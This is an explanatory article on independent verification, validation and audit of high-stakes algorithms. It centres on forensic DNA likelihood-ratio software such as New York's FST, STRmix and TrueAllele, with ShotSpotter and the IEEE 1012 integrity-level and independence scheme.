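# Independent Testing and Audit of High-Stakes Algorithms, with the IEEE and NIST Approaches to Stress Testing

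## What counts as an independent test of a high-stakes algorithm?

A high-stakes algorithm is software whose output can cause a person to lose their liberty, livelihood, health or a public benefit. Employers use such software to sort job applicants, welfare agencies to judge who qualifies for payments, and police laboratories to link a suspect to a crime scene. The people affected can seldom check the result. Matthews, Hedin and Canellas therefore argue in *Trustworthy Evidence for Trustworthy Technology* that the burden of proof should fall on whoever builds and runs the system. They wrote the paper for two committees of the engineering association IEEE, and it is advocacy, not a standard. Placing the burden of proof on builders and operators does not settle who should check the evidence they provide.

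In the loosest sense, a test is independent if anyone other than the developer runs it. Software engineers have a stricter term, independent verification and validation, for checks by a group whose staff, tools, management and funding are separate from the developer's. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from people using "independent" to mean different degrees of separation from the developer.

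### Verification, validation, stress tests and audits

Verification is checking that the makers built a system to its specification, while validation is checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Suppose a smoke alarm's specification calls for a siren of 85 decibels within 30 seconds of the smoke reaching a certain density. An engineer who blows measured smoke at the alarm and reads a sound meter is doing verification. The alarm can pass and still fail validation if it hangs in the hallway and the family, asleep behind closed doors, can't hear it.

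A stress test uses difficult, extreme or unusual inputs to find where a system fails. For a smoke alarm, these might include shower steam, a nearly flat battery, or a sofa that smoulders for an hour before it flames. An audit is an independent assessment of a system against stated expectations, meant to hold someone accountable for the result. For example, a fire inspector audits a building's alarms by checking them against the fire code, and the landlord is accountable for what the inspector finds. The categories overlap, since an inspector may well use steam and smoke in an audit.

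Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, explained the difference between verification and validation at a workshop on police use of DNA technology, whose proceedings include the National Academies' *Probabilistic Genotyping* (2024). She said verification concerns whether the builders made the product correctly, and validation whether they made the right product. Forensic laboratories tend to call all of their testing validation, including checks that a program calculates correctly, which a software engineer would call verification.

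### Who runs the test, and whether they see the code

A developer testing its own algorithm knows the design fully but usually has a commercial interest in the outcome. The user, such as a crime laboratory or a hospital, knows its equipment, staff and caseload, but has often already paid for the product. An outside party, such as a university group, a government laboratory or an expert working for the defence, may have no stake in the outcome but very little access.

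Testers also differ in whether they can read the source code. Those who can are able to run small parts of the program separately and find lines that no test has exercised. Other testers feed in cases whose correct answers they know and compare the outputs, which engineers call black-box testing. Neither method replaces the other. Reading the code can reveal a fault that only one input in ten million would trigger, though the code alone may give little idea of how often real users will encounter it. Black-box testing covers the whole system, including the operator, but it doesn't show how the system handles inputs the testers did not think to try.

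### From a swab to a likelihood ratio

Vendors, laboratories and defence experts have argued over independent testing in most detail for probabilistic genotyping software, which computes how strongly a DNA sample, often a mixture from several people, supports the claim that a particular person contributed to it. The two leading products in the United States are STRmix and TrueAllele. STRmix's creators announced in March 2025 that 91 US forensic laboratories and 29 elsewhere were using the program, and that it had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases (cited in Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026, *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*).

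*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review from the US measurement agency NIST, divides DNA analysis into measurement and interpretation. Measurement begins when someone swabs an object, such as the grip of a gun. The laboratory extracts the DNA from the swab, measures how much there is, and uses a reaction called PCR to copy 20 or more chosen places in the genome. At each place, a short stretch of DNA repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. These variants are called alleles. Everyone inherits one from each parent, and sometimes the two are the same. An instrument then sorts the copies by length and produces a chart of peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly indicates how much DNA carried it.

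With tiny samples, the chart depends partly on chance. Norah Rudin, a forensic DNA consultant, told the National Academies workshop that an analyst who amplifies the same sample five times may get five different results.

Interpretation starts with several judgement calls. The laboratory sets a height below which it ignores peaks as background noise. The analyst decides whether a small peak is a real allele or "stutter", a by-product of the copying that typically appears one repeat away from a true allele and can look exactly like a minor contributor's allele. The analyst also estimates how many people are in the mixture. A person normally has at most two alleles at a place, so five real peaks there mean at least three people. There could be four, because people share common alleles and a faint contributor's alleles can be missing from the chart. Most of the programs need this estimate as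 an input, so a mistake in it affects the calculation.

The analyst then sets up two rival hypotheses. For a three-person mixture, H1 would typically be that the suspect and two unknown, unrelated people contributed, and H2 that three unknown, unrelated people did. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence, E, if H1 is true, divided by its probability if H2 is true:

LR = Pr(E | H1) / Pr(E | H2)

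The vertical bar reads "given". To arrive at the two probabilities, the program works through the possible combinations of the contributors' genotypes, a genotype being a person's pair of alleles at a place. Gill, Benschop and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, write S_j for the j-th combination and w_j for its weight, which is the probability of getting this particular chart if that combination were the true one. The program multiplies each weight by the probability of the combination under the hypothesis and adds up the products:

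LR = Σ w_j Pr(S_j | H1) / Σ w_j Pr(S_j | H2)

Under H1, any combination that lacks the suspect's genotype has probability zero and adds nothing to the numerator. The remaining probabilities come from population data on how common each allele is. Older methods treated each combination as either possible or impossible, with a weight of 1 or 0. STRmix and TrueAllele use peak heights to assign graded weights and, unlike the older methods, can allow for alleles that have dropped out.

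### What a ratio of 1,000 means

Suppose the numerator of the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and the denominator is 0.0005, which makes the ratio 1,000. An analyst could correctly report that the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did instead. On the verbal scale that the US Department of Justice adopted in 2018, this is "moderate support", while "very strong support" starts above one million.

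Reading this as a 1,000 to 1 chance that the suspect is guilty is a mistake that lawyers and statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Butler and colleagues borrow an old illustration that a cow almost certainly has four legs, but this doesn't make it almost certain that a four-legged animal is a cow.

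By Bayes' theorem, the odds on a hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the suspect and 10,000 other people in a town could all equally well have left the DNA, the odds that the suspect left it start at 1 to 10,000. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. The same ratio would give odds of 1,000 to 1 only if the other evidence had already made it as likely as not that the suspect left the DNA.

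Even those would be only the odds that a person contributed DNA, which does not establish guilt. A person can pick up someone else's DNA in a handshake and leave it on a surface that the other person never touched. The likelihood ratio in this form does not indicate how or when the DNA got there.

The likelihood ratio also depends heavily on the question. Butler and colleagues reproduce a textbook exercise by Jo-Anne Bright and Michael Coble, who took one chart of a two-person mixture, at two places in the genome, and varied the assumptions. They got a ratio of 4,143 when they assumed that the victim was one of the contributors. The simplest population model gave 2,895, and a 1 percent correction for shared ancestry brought that down to 1,144. When the alternative source was the suspect's untested brother, the ratio was 8. All four numbers were calculated correctly, and Butler and colleagues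 conclude that there is "no single, true likelihood ratio" for any given sample.

### Ground truth, false inclusions and false exclusions

Testers cannot look up the correct ratio and compare, but they can know whose DNA is in a sample. Ground truth is this correct answer, known in advance because the testers made or checked the sample themselves, for instance by mixing DNA from three volunteers. A false inclusion is a result that wrongly supports the claim that a person contributed DNA, here a ratio above 1 for someone whose DNA is not in the sample. A false exclusion is a ratio below 1 for someone whose DNA is in the sample. Crime-scene samples come without ground truth, so testers cannot simply count the errors in past casework.

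A false inclusion can occur without a bug, because an innocent person may happen to share many alleles with the real contributors, and a sound program will then sometimes produce a ratio above 1. Testers can check how often this happens. According to Gill and colleagues, at most 1 in x non-contributors should have a ratio above x. In the toy example, no more than about one non-contributor in 1,000 should score above 1,000, and a laboratory could test that. Checking a ratio of a billion directly would take more than a billion comparisons, so testers have to use statistical shortcuts. Laboratories do get ratios that large and much larger. In one STRmix exercise that Gill and colleagues describe, all 176 responses for a single sample were above 10^28.

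The other sample in that exercise is probably the more instructive one. Of 173 responses, nine wrongly excluded a true contributor, because the analysts had put the number of contributors one too low. The program may well have done exactly what its specification required with the number it got. A team that verified only the code could have passed it, and the answer would still have been wrong. (Several of the review's authors develop such software themselves, so they had no obvious reason to play the result up, though they also had some reason to locate the trouble in the human input.)

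### Developmental and internal validation

Forensic science distinguishes validation for a method's developer from validation for the laboratory that will use it. The FBI's older *Standards for Forensic DNA Testing Labs* defines developmental validation as gathering test data on a new method to establish its conditions and limitations, and internal validation as gathering test data inside a laboratory to show that an established method performs there as expected. In practice, the developer carries out developmental validation, or has it done, before laboratories adopt the method, and each laboratory carries out internal validation with its own equipment and procedures.

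ASB 018, a US standard for this kind of software published in 2020 by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board, requires both developmental and internal validation. The developer may do the developmental validation itself, according to the clause as reproduced by Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele. In its draft guidelines, SWGDAM (2026), an FBI-sponsored working group on DNA methods, describes internal validation as a supplement to developmental validation. The internal studies it lists cover known samples or mock evidence, sensitivity, precision and accuracy, mixtures, and contamination, each "as applicable". A laboratory can use the results to work out its validated range, the conditions over which tests have shown acceptable performance.

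Whether an internal validation is independent depends on how independence is defined. Jin and colleagues treat these studies as audits, using a definition from earlier work by Birhane and colleagues that includes the phrase "independent assessment." The laboratory meets the loosest standard of independence because it did not write the software. But it also picks the test samples and interprets the results, and its own technical leader then declares the method fit for casework. At the National Academies workshop, Rebecca Wexler, a law professor at Berkeley, asked for a stricter standard, review by people with no stake in the outcome. A laboratory that wants to start using a program it has bought has such a stake, even if its scientists are careful.

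Who runs a test may matter less than whether others can see the data. After NIST circulated a draft of its review, several laboratories pointed out that outside assessors had already examined their validation studies during accreditation, and they invited the NIST team to examine the studies privately too. Butler and colleagues declined. They reasoned that a private review would only replace trust in the laboratory with trust in NIST's authors, while public data would let others judge for themselves.

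### IEEE, NIST and the courts

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that the IEEE Computer Society describes as a public charity and the world's largest technical professional organization. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association, calls its work "voluntary consensus standardization". According to IEEE, anyone with a direct and material interest can join the working group for a standard, and a draft needs at least 75 percent of the votes in a formal ballot. Following a standard is voluntary unless a legislature, a regulator or a customer requires it. The most relevant standard here is IEEE 1012, on verification and validation. It calls for more rigorous checks on systems with a higher integrity level, which is a grade for the consequence and likelihood of failure.

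The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a non-regulatory research agency within the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement science, standards and technology. It can run tests, supply reference materials and publish reviews, but it cannot order a crime laboratory to stop using a program.

In US courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear scientific evidence. Under the Frye test, the judge considers whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. This test dates from a 1923 case about a forerunner of the lie detector, and Matthews and colleagues find that nine states still use it in some form. Under the Daubert test, which the Supreme Court set out in 1993, judges weigh general acceptance alongside testing, peer review, the error rate, and whether standards exist for the method's use. The federal courts follow Daubert, as do about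 27 states in whole or in part.

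## Why is the developer's own testing not enough?

The crime laboratory in New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner designed its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), chose the samples used to validate it, and was the only laboratory to adopt it. The laboratory began using FST in casework in 2011 and, by its own estimate, used it in about 1,350 cases over the next five and a half years. Defence lawyers repeatedly asked for the code, but the laboratory refused because it considered the code proprietary. A judge eventually let outsiders examine it, and their findings have become a standard argument for outside testing, though the details are less damning than the usual short account suggests.

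### The undisclosed function in New York's program

The laboratory did test FST on 439 mixtures of two or three people's DNA, which it made using blood, cheek swabs and handled objects such as pens. It compared each mixture with its known contributors and with 1,246 people who had not contributed. The state's forensic science commission approved the program based on that study, according to *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019).

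Early in 2011, after the commission had approved FST, staff noticed a problem in the program's mathematics that could skew a result. They took the program offline, rewrote parts of the code and resumed casework that July after what they called a "performance check". They did not repeat the full validation or tell the commission. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Labs Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports these facts from a sworn statement by Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the laboratory. The program that analysts used in casework was therefore probably slightly different from the one the commission had approved.

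Defence lawyers had also begun to suspect a problem after writing their own version of FST and running it on the laboratory's validation data, according to their account published by CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics. Many of the answers matched, but some did not, and the lawyers could not work out whether the mistake was in their program or the laboratory's.

In July 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to give Kevin Johnson's defence the FST code. Police had found two pistols where Johnson was staying, and FST had produced likelihood ratios of 156 for one and 66 million for the other. The defence hired Nathan Adams, a computer scientist at a forensics consultancy, who became the first defence expert to read the code. He found a function named CheckFrequencyForRemoval that the laboratory had left out of its published method.

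For each locus, or place in the genome, the function adds up the frequencies of the sample's alleles in each of four population groups. If the total reaches 97 percent in any group, FST leaves that locus out. This makes some sense, since almost anyone would fit a sample whose alleles cover nearly the whole population. But Matthews and colleagues think the laboratory added the function as a workaround, because contamination and other complications could push the total above 100 percent, which should be impossible. FST multiplies the ratios from all the loci, so leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1. The program did not alert the analyst when it left out a locus.

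Caproni's order barred Adams from discussing what he had seen. She lifted it in October 2017 at the request of ProPublica, a news organisation, which had help from a Yale Law School clinic. The laboratory did not oppose the request, but its lawyer wrote that it "continues to stand behind the science" and that critics had misunderstood the code. Lien had already argued that the change did not affect the method and so needed no new approval. By the time the order was lifted, the laboratory had replaced FST with STRmix, saying it did so to modernise and not because it doubted FST's accuracy (Duke Law, *Two Techniques Used by NYC Chief Medical Examiners Office to Analyze DNA*, 2017).

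New York's highest court objected in a 2020 ruling that FST's sole developer was also its sole user, and called this "an invitation to bias". The legal blog post *The New York Court of Appeals Returns* (2022) quotes the ruling.

### How much the discarded data mattered

Once the code was public, Matthews and colleagues could run FST with the function switched on and off. This group was not neutral either, since it included Adams and two Legal Aid lawyers. The function discarded data in 104 of the 439 validation mixtures. It changed the verbal label on the result in 36 of 1,245 comparisons with true contributors. Three true contributors went from included to excluded, and one went the other way.

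The team compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to it, making 28,000 comparisons in all. Turning the function on changed four non-contributors from correctly excluded to falsely included, and five the other way. In the abstract of the published version, Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function "skewed results toward false inclusion", but their counts give that only limited support. FST calculated a ratio for each of the four population groups, and the laboratory reported the lowest. Using the lowest ratio, there were 23 false inclusions with the function on and 23 with it off. The false inclusions tended to be stronger with the function on, when nine had a ratio above 10, compared with five when it was off.

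On average, therefore, the change had little effect on what a jury heard, though it could have helped or hurt any one defendant. The authors found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to harm the defence, but they did see a willingness to "put in sloppy fixes". The worse failing is probably that nobody published a measurement of the effect until outsiders did, about eight years after the change and after the laboratory had stopped using the program.

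### Two programs and one fingernail sample

In 2016 the two leading commercial programs seemed to produce opposite results from the same DNA. Prosecutors in northern New York had charged Oral Nicholas Hillary with murdering a 12-year-old boy, Garrett Phillips. The sample from Garrett's fingernails contained about 100 parts of his own DNA to one part of someone else's. John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, reported a likelihood ratio of 526,000 in favour of Hillary being a contributor, with a lower bound of 335,000. Cybergenetics examined more than a hundred items with TrueAllele and found nothing that connected Hillary to the DNA evidence.

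The dispute was over the threshold below which peaks are ignored. Buckleton used 50 units, which the state police laboratory had validated. At that setting, according to STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, 11 alleles matched Hillary and none was left unexplained. Mark Perlin, the head of Cybergenetics, argued that peaks between 30 and 50 units could help clear Hillary, and that STRmix itself would exclude him at a threshold of 30, according to the company's *STRmix precluded as inadmissible DNA evidence in Hillary case* (2016). Cybergenetics later maintained that there had been "no conflict" between the programs. If that is right, changing one setting moved the result from a likelihood ratio in the hundreds of thousands, in favour of Hillary having contributed DNA, to an exclusion.

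The judge excluded the STRmix result without deciding which analysis was correct. He agreed that STRmix had been through developmental validation and was generally accepted, but he excluded its result because the police laboratory had never validated the program internally. Buckleton had used settings from other laboratories. The developer's testing, however good, could not show how STRmix would perform on this laboratory's data.

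A later federal case had a milder version of the same problem. Both programs' results supported the view that the defendant had not contributed, but STRmix's ratio was 24 and TrueAllele's was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, according to *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*. Cybergenetics replied that the two programs had been given very different amounts of peak data.

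*When Trusted Black Boxes Don't Agree* (Matthews, Northup and colleagues, 2020) looked for such differences by running FST and two open-source programs, LRmix and EuroForMix, on the New York validation mixtures, with about 1,200 comparisons for true contributors and 336,000 for non-contributors. On average, all three programs correctly favored inclusion for true contributors and exclusion for non-contributors, but the strength of their results differed. For non-contributors, LRmix favored exclusion more strongly than FST did, and EuroForMix less strongly.

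The team then matched the two open-source programs' settings to FST's as closely as possible. The F statistic, which compares the gaps between the programs' averages with the variation within each program's results, fell from more than 8,000 to less than 100. The remaining differences were still statistically significant, but with hundreds of thousands of comparisons, even a trivial gap would be. The size of the drop seems more informative and suggests that most of the disagreement came from settings.

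Two settings in LRmix strongly affected its results. Raising the assumed rate at which alleles drop out of the chart pushed results towards inclusion, while raising theta, the correction for shared ancestry, pushed them towards exclusion. Across the values the team tried, changing either setting alone could move the average result for true contributors from inclusion to exclusion. The team worries that a theta chosen for a large, genetically diverse population could produce more false inclusions in a small, closely related community.

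### Who has a reason to look for faults

Matthews and colleagues explain the persistence of such problems by incentives. A phone maker fixes bugs because its customers can complain or leave. The customer for forensic software is a laboratory, which may want to interpret more samples or close more cases, and neither is the same as getting the samples right. The person harmed by an error is a defendant, and people may put a defendant's complaint about the software down to guilt. Developers who design their own validation studies are also likely to set out to show that the program works. The authors want testers who earn a reward for finding flaws, and they want laboratories to run more than one program on real cases. (Two programs can share a mistake, of course, and when they disagree someone still has to find out why.)

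The published validation studies of TrueAllele illustrate this concern. The NIST review by Butler and colleagues lists eight. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) reports that Perlin, the program's developer, co-wrote seven of them, and that the eighth thanks him and two of his employees for their guidance.

This does not make the results wrong, since inventors commonly run the first tests of what they invent. But readers of those eight studies have no check from people outside the company. They have to trust its staff not to have favoured samples that the program handles well, which can happen without dishonesty. In 2016 PCAST, a council of scientists advising the US president, asked for validation by people "with no stake in the outcome", repeated by separate groups. Forensic laboratories answered that they had done more testing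 than the council acknowledged. The D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences' *SAB Statement in Response to PCAST Report* cites an internal study of more than 10,000 comparisons, with mixtures of up to five people. That is real evidence from outside the developer, although the laboratory had an interest in keeping its program.

Courts have not treated a developer's authorship of validation studies as decisive. In *People v Wakefield*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) upheld a trial judge's acceptance of the DNA program TrueAllele. Law360's *Gilgo Beach DNA Evidence Ruling May Propel New Methods* reports that the judge in New York's Gilgo Beach murder case admitted evidence from a newer program, IBDGem, even though the defence complained that its inventor had performed all of its validation studies.

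### An accuracy figure built on customer complaints

The same question has come up over ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones and software to detect gunfire and alert the police. The software classifies a bang and estimates where it came from, and an employee can overrule it, all within about a minute. The company bases its public case for the system's accuracy on a 2021 document from the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics, titled "Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy", which reports an accuracy of 97.59 percent and a false positive rate of 0.41 percent.

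Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), in *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter*, object that these figures are based on errors that police departments chose to report. An officer who finds nothing at the scene may not report a false alarm, and nobody may notice a shot that the system missed. In Chicago, police found no evidence of a gun crime after 91 percent of alerts (45,620 of 50,176) in 2020 and the first half of 2021. In response to a subpoena for the results of live-fire tests in the city, a company vice president said that there had been none and that "no documentation or materials exist."

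The 91 percent is not a false alarm rate either. Somebody can fire a gun, hit nothing and leave before the police arrive. The true rate could lie anywhere between the two figures, and finding it would take a controlled test in which testers fire guns and make other loud noises at known places and times. The consultancy was a separate company, yet it could not get that answer from complaint records. (The critics have their own interest here. Two of the three work for TestPros and regularly do the kind of verification that the report recommends.)

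### The developers' case for testing over code review

STRmix's developers accept that independent checks are reasonable, but they think critics have chosen the wrong kind. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, 2022) records how all 14 coding faults known to have been in STRmix after release came to light. People found three by noticing an odd result in ordinary use, and the other eleven by recalculating intermediate steps separately and comparing the numbers. Neither code review nor a court case uncovered any of them.

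The fault raised most often in court arguments appeared in Queensland, Australia, in December 2014, when staff noticed that a STRmix run and a database search gave slightly different ratios for the same person. The fault occurred only in rare circumstances. Overestimating the number of contributors made it worse, and the developers had unintentionally encouraged this by suggesting that a high estimate was safer. They released a corrected version within two weeks. The laboratory issued new statements in 23 cases, where the ratio changed slightly. The reported ratio stayed the same in another 37 cases, partly because Australian laboratories report nothing above 100 billion. Buckleton and colleagues doubt that a code reviewer could have found this fault, but concede that ordinary testing would probably have missed it too.

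Other programs have had larger faults. In a joint exercise, developers of STRmix and EuroForMix ran both programs on the same mixtures. For one true contributor to a four-person mixture, STRmix gave a ratio of about 6 × 10^19 and EuroForMix gave about 0.02, a false exclusion. A human reader could easily pick out the person's alleles at one locus on the chart, so EuroForMix had to be wrong. Its main developer, Øyvind Bleka, found the faulty instruction. Buckleton and colleagues could not see the mistake even after he pointed them to the right section of the code. Correcting the fault changed the ratio by a factor of more than 1,000 for 9 of 52 true contributors and 718 of 3,198 non-contributors.

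EuroForMix's code had been public throughout, as had the code of Lab Retriever, another DNA program. Buckleton's team helped find two faults in Lab Retriever with about the simplest test possible, a clean sample from one person. One was a set of wrong entries in the files of allele probabilities, and the other made the program treat any drop-out rate below 5 percent as 5 percent. The authors conclude that publishing code can create a false impression that someone has checked it. They still believe that defendants should have access to code review, but they expect it to find little unless the reviewer can also run the program, so they lend defence experts a working copy.

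The tally is good evidence for testing but weaker evidence against reading the code, because the number of faults a method finds depends on how much people use it. Laboratories run STRmix constantly, while the outside reviews the authors have in mind tend to be short and supervised. Their figures also support outside testing more than they acknowledge, since customers, not the developers, noticed five of the 14 STRmix faults. The authors also ask why developmental validation didn't catch such a large error in EuroForMix, and assume that the relevant four-person tests were either missing or not examined closely enough.

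### What reading finds and what running finds

The two sides disagree about how Adams found the function in FST. Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* credits his reading of the code. Buckleton and colleagues credit testing, and quote an email from Adams in support. His team had rerun a validation sample called "pen B", got a different ratio from the one in the laboratory's study, and traced the difference to the function. Both accounts seem correct but incomplete. The defence lawyers who wrote their own version of FST had also seen mismatches, but could not explain them without the code.

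Pen B also shows why the effect is hard to judge from outside. FST had left out three loci, whose ratios should have been 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. Their product is about 2.2, so leaving them out made the evidence against a suspect a little weaker. Dropping only the first would have nearly doubled the overall ratio.

Reading source code works best for finding features that a programmer added deliberately but did not publish. The FST function had a plain comment above it describing what it did, and Buckleton and colleagues agree that a reviewer could have found it. They say the same about the flaw in Kerberos, an open-source security program whose weak random number generator became known in 1988. A programmer added better code the next year, but the program never used it, and until 1995 everyone assumed the problem was fixed. Uncovering the cheating software in Volkswagen's diesel cars took both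 reading code and testing. The software turned on the full emissions controls only when it detected an official test, so the official test could not expose it. Researchers in West Virginia caught the excess emissions in their own tests, and a team in San Diego later found the responsible code.

Running the program is better for finding faults that arise when individually plausible instructions interact. The EuroForMix error was one such fault. Another was in the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients between 1985 and 1987. If an operator edited the settings within about eight seconds, the machine could miss the change. Nobody understood the fault until a physicist and an operator reproduced the sequence by hand. Abebe and colleagues point out that running the program is also the only way to get an error rate.

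Some failures involve no coding error. NASA's satellite software omitted ozone readings far from the expected values, as its designers intended, so a large loss over Antarctica went unreported until a British team measured it from the ground in 1985. The threshold in the Hillary case was a similar problem. STRmix may have calculated correctly at both 30 and 50 units, but a tester would have had to run it at both settings to learn how much the result depended on the threshold.

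## What does IEEE require of independent testers?

IEEE 1012 calls for both reading the code and running the program, and how much of each depends on the harm a failure could do. In *Trustworthy Evidence for Trustworthy Technology*, Matthews and colleagues report that engineers have applied the standard to nuclear weapons systems and crewed spacecraft, and they want it applied to software that affects people's liberty, jobs and homes. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) takes its definition of verification from IEEE 1012. As a process standard, IEEE 1012 lists the checks a project must carry out and the records it must keep, but it does not set a level of performance for the finished software.

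### From consequence to integrity level

In the 2004 edition, which IEEE (2005) published the following June, testers begin by working out what would happen if each component of a system failed. They then estimate how often the system will be in a state that contributes to the failure. The two answers together give an integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. An annex supplies the grid:

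| Consequence of an error | Reasonable likelihood | Probable | Occasional | Infrequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: a death, total failure of the mission, or extensive financial or social loss | 4 | 4 | 4 or 3 | 3 |
| Critical: major permanent injury, major damage to the system, or major financial or social loss | 4 | 4 or 3 | 3 | 2 or 1 |
| Marginal: severe injury or illness, or some financial or social loss | 3 | 3 or 2 | 2 or 1 | 1 |
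| Negligible: minor injury, or inconvenience to the operator | 2 | 2 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Reasonable" is the most likely of the four categories. The likelihood columns refer to how often conditions arise in which the software could go wrong, not how often it does go wrong, which nobody may know before testing. For DNA software, one such condition is a faint mixture in which some of a contributor's alleles have dropped out, which a busy laboratory will see regularly.

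IEEE's definitions do not mention prison, but a false inclusion could help imprison an innocent person for decades, and it is hard to see that as less than an extensive social loss. If difficult samples turn up at least occasionally, DNA software belongs at level 4 or 3. A developer who wanted a lower grade could argue that the loss is only "major" and that the troublesome conditions are infrequent, perhaps citing the rare circumstances behind STRmix's Queensland fault. That would put the same program in the cell marked "2 or 1". The grid allows this lower grade, though it would be difficult to defend in public.

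A music recommender that plays a song the listener dislikes causes negligible harm. Since this can happen often, the recommender gets a 2 on the grid, or a 1 if bad suggestions are rarer. The main text of the standard has another example scheme, based on the consequence and whether it can be mitigated, under which the recommender would get a 1. DNA software would also get a 4 or a 3 under that scheme, depending on whether a retest by the defence or an appeal counts as mitigation. Projects may use either scheme or their own, as long as they document how it corresponds to the standard's levels.

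"Social loss" is the term most open to dispute. Matthews and colleagues want it read broadly and give the example of software that assigns children to schools. The algorithm may be simple and work exactly as its designers intended, but in a district with very unequal schools, being assigned to a badly funded one is a serious loss to the child.

IEEE recommends that the acquirer, the supplier, the developer and any independent authority, such as a regulator, agree on the levels. For DNA software, that would mean the laboratory, the vendor and perhaps an accreditation body. Defendants would not be included, although the levels grade consequences that fall mostly on them.

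### What each level requires

The integrity level determines the minimum set of tasks for testers. During development, they evaluate the requirements, trace them through the design into the code, and analyse hazards and security risks. They also plan tests of single components, components working together, and the whole system, as well as tests to decide whether the customer should accept it. A higher level requires more tasks and more thorough work on each. In IEEE's example, a hazard analysis at level 4 might consider failures module by module and leave a formal record, while one at level 3 might cover only significant failures, with informal notes from a design review.

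Tracing requirements would probably have exposed the undisclosed function in New York's FST. One aim of the design checks is to show that nobody has introduced unintended features, and a function that discards whole loci with no published requirement behind it ought to stand out. The standard also requires someone to assess each proposed change, identify the requirements it affects and decide which checks to repeat. New York's laboratory left this kind of decision to its own staff, who settled for a "performance check" on the rewritten FST.

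A laboratory that buys finished software usually lacks the design documents that these tasks need, so IEEE lists substitutes in decreasing order of preference. The list starts with black-box testing and a review of the developer's own test results. The program's operating history and interviews with its users or developers come next, followed by decompiling the program to recover something like its source code. Writing a separate version and comparing the answers, as the defence lawyers did with FST, is near the bottom. IEEE also gives drawbacks. For example, black-box testing misses any error that does not show in the outputs, and reviewing the developer's results is "not a totally independent analysis".

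If none of these methods provides the appropriate level of checking, the buyer may still use the software but must recognise the risk and plan for it. This exception is sensible enough when a failure would harm the buyer, but it is a large one when a laboratory accepts the risk and a failure would harm a defendant.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Technical independence means the testers took no part in developing the system, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools. It guards against testers sharing the developers' blind spots. If someone had checked Lab Retriever, the open-source DNA program, against a calculator that used the same faulty table of allele probabilities, the two would have agreed despite the error. IEEE allows shared tools where a separate version would cost too much, but the testers must first check them for errors that could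 hide errors in the software.

Managerial independence means that the testers work in a different organisation from the developers and the project's managers. The testers choose which parts to examine, how, and when. They report their findings to the developers and the managers at the same time, without needing anyone's approval. This stops a developer from steering them towards the parts that work well, or from holding back a bad result.

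Financial independence means that the developer does not control the testers' budget, so it cannot cut their funding when the findings are awkward or the project runs late. Such pressure can arise without bad intent. In a 1993 report on the Space Shuttle's flight software, the National Academies observed that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to reduce independent checks just when they should expand them.

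Many projects fall short on at least one of the three, and IEEE describes five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | How it works | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation does the checks | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | The lead contractor hires the testers, who report to it | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | Outside testers work beside the developers and give quick feedback | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
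| Internal | The developer's own staff do the checks | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff check mainly that colleagues followed procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

IEEE associates the classical arrangement with level 4 and considers the modified one appropriate for level 3. Even in the internal arrangement, it prefers testers who were not directly involved in development. The published validation of TrueAllele falls short of that preference because the program's developer co-wrote most of it.

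The standard requires independence less clearly than its advocates suggest. Matthews and colleagues write that it requires all three kinds where catastrophic consequences could occasionally occur or critical ones probably will. The 2004 text is weaker, because it does not assign the checks to any particular organisation. Both the grid and the definition of independence are in annexes that IEEE marks "informative", meaning they are guidance and not obligation, and IEEE still labels them that way in the contents list of the 2012 edition. The obligation comes from outside the standard, since according to the annex the classical arrangement is generally required at level 4 "through regulations and standards imposed on the system development".

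Matthews and colleagues quote several sentences from the 2016 edition that contain the word "requires". These closely match sentences in the older annex that explain what independence consists of. A company could probably have conformed to the 2004 edition with its own staff doing all the checking, unless a law or contract required more.

The advocates are also stricter about who counts as independent. IEEE's definition is mainly about distance from the developer, and a crime laboratory that bought STRmix is separate from the people who wrote it. But Matthews and colleagues exclude anyone who creates, buys or operates a system or uses its results, which rules out police, laboratories and prosecutors. A buyer may still pay an outside party to do the work. Matthews (2024), in *Independent Verification and Validation of Software*, told the National Academies workshop that neither laboratory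 validation studies nor peer review amounts to verification and validation of software. A journal's reviewers judge whether a paper deserves other scientists' attention, normally without access to the program.

### The 2024 edition

IEEE's standards board approved the current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, in November 2024, and IEEE (2025) published it the following August to replace the 2016 edition. The standard began in 1986 as a guide to planning software checks, and since the 2012 edition it has covered systems and hardware as well as software.

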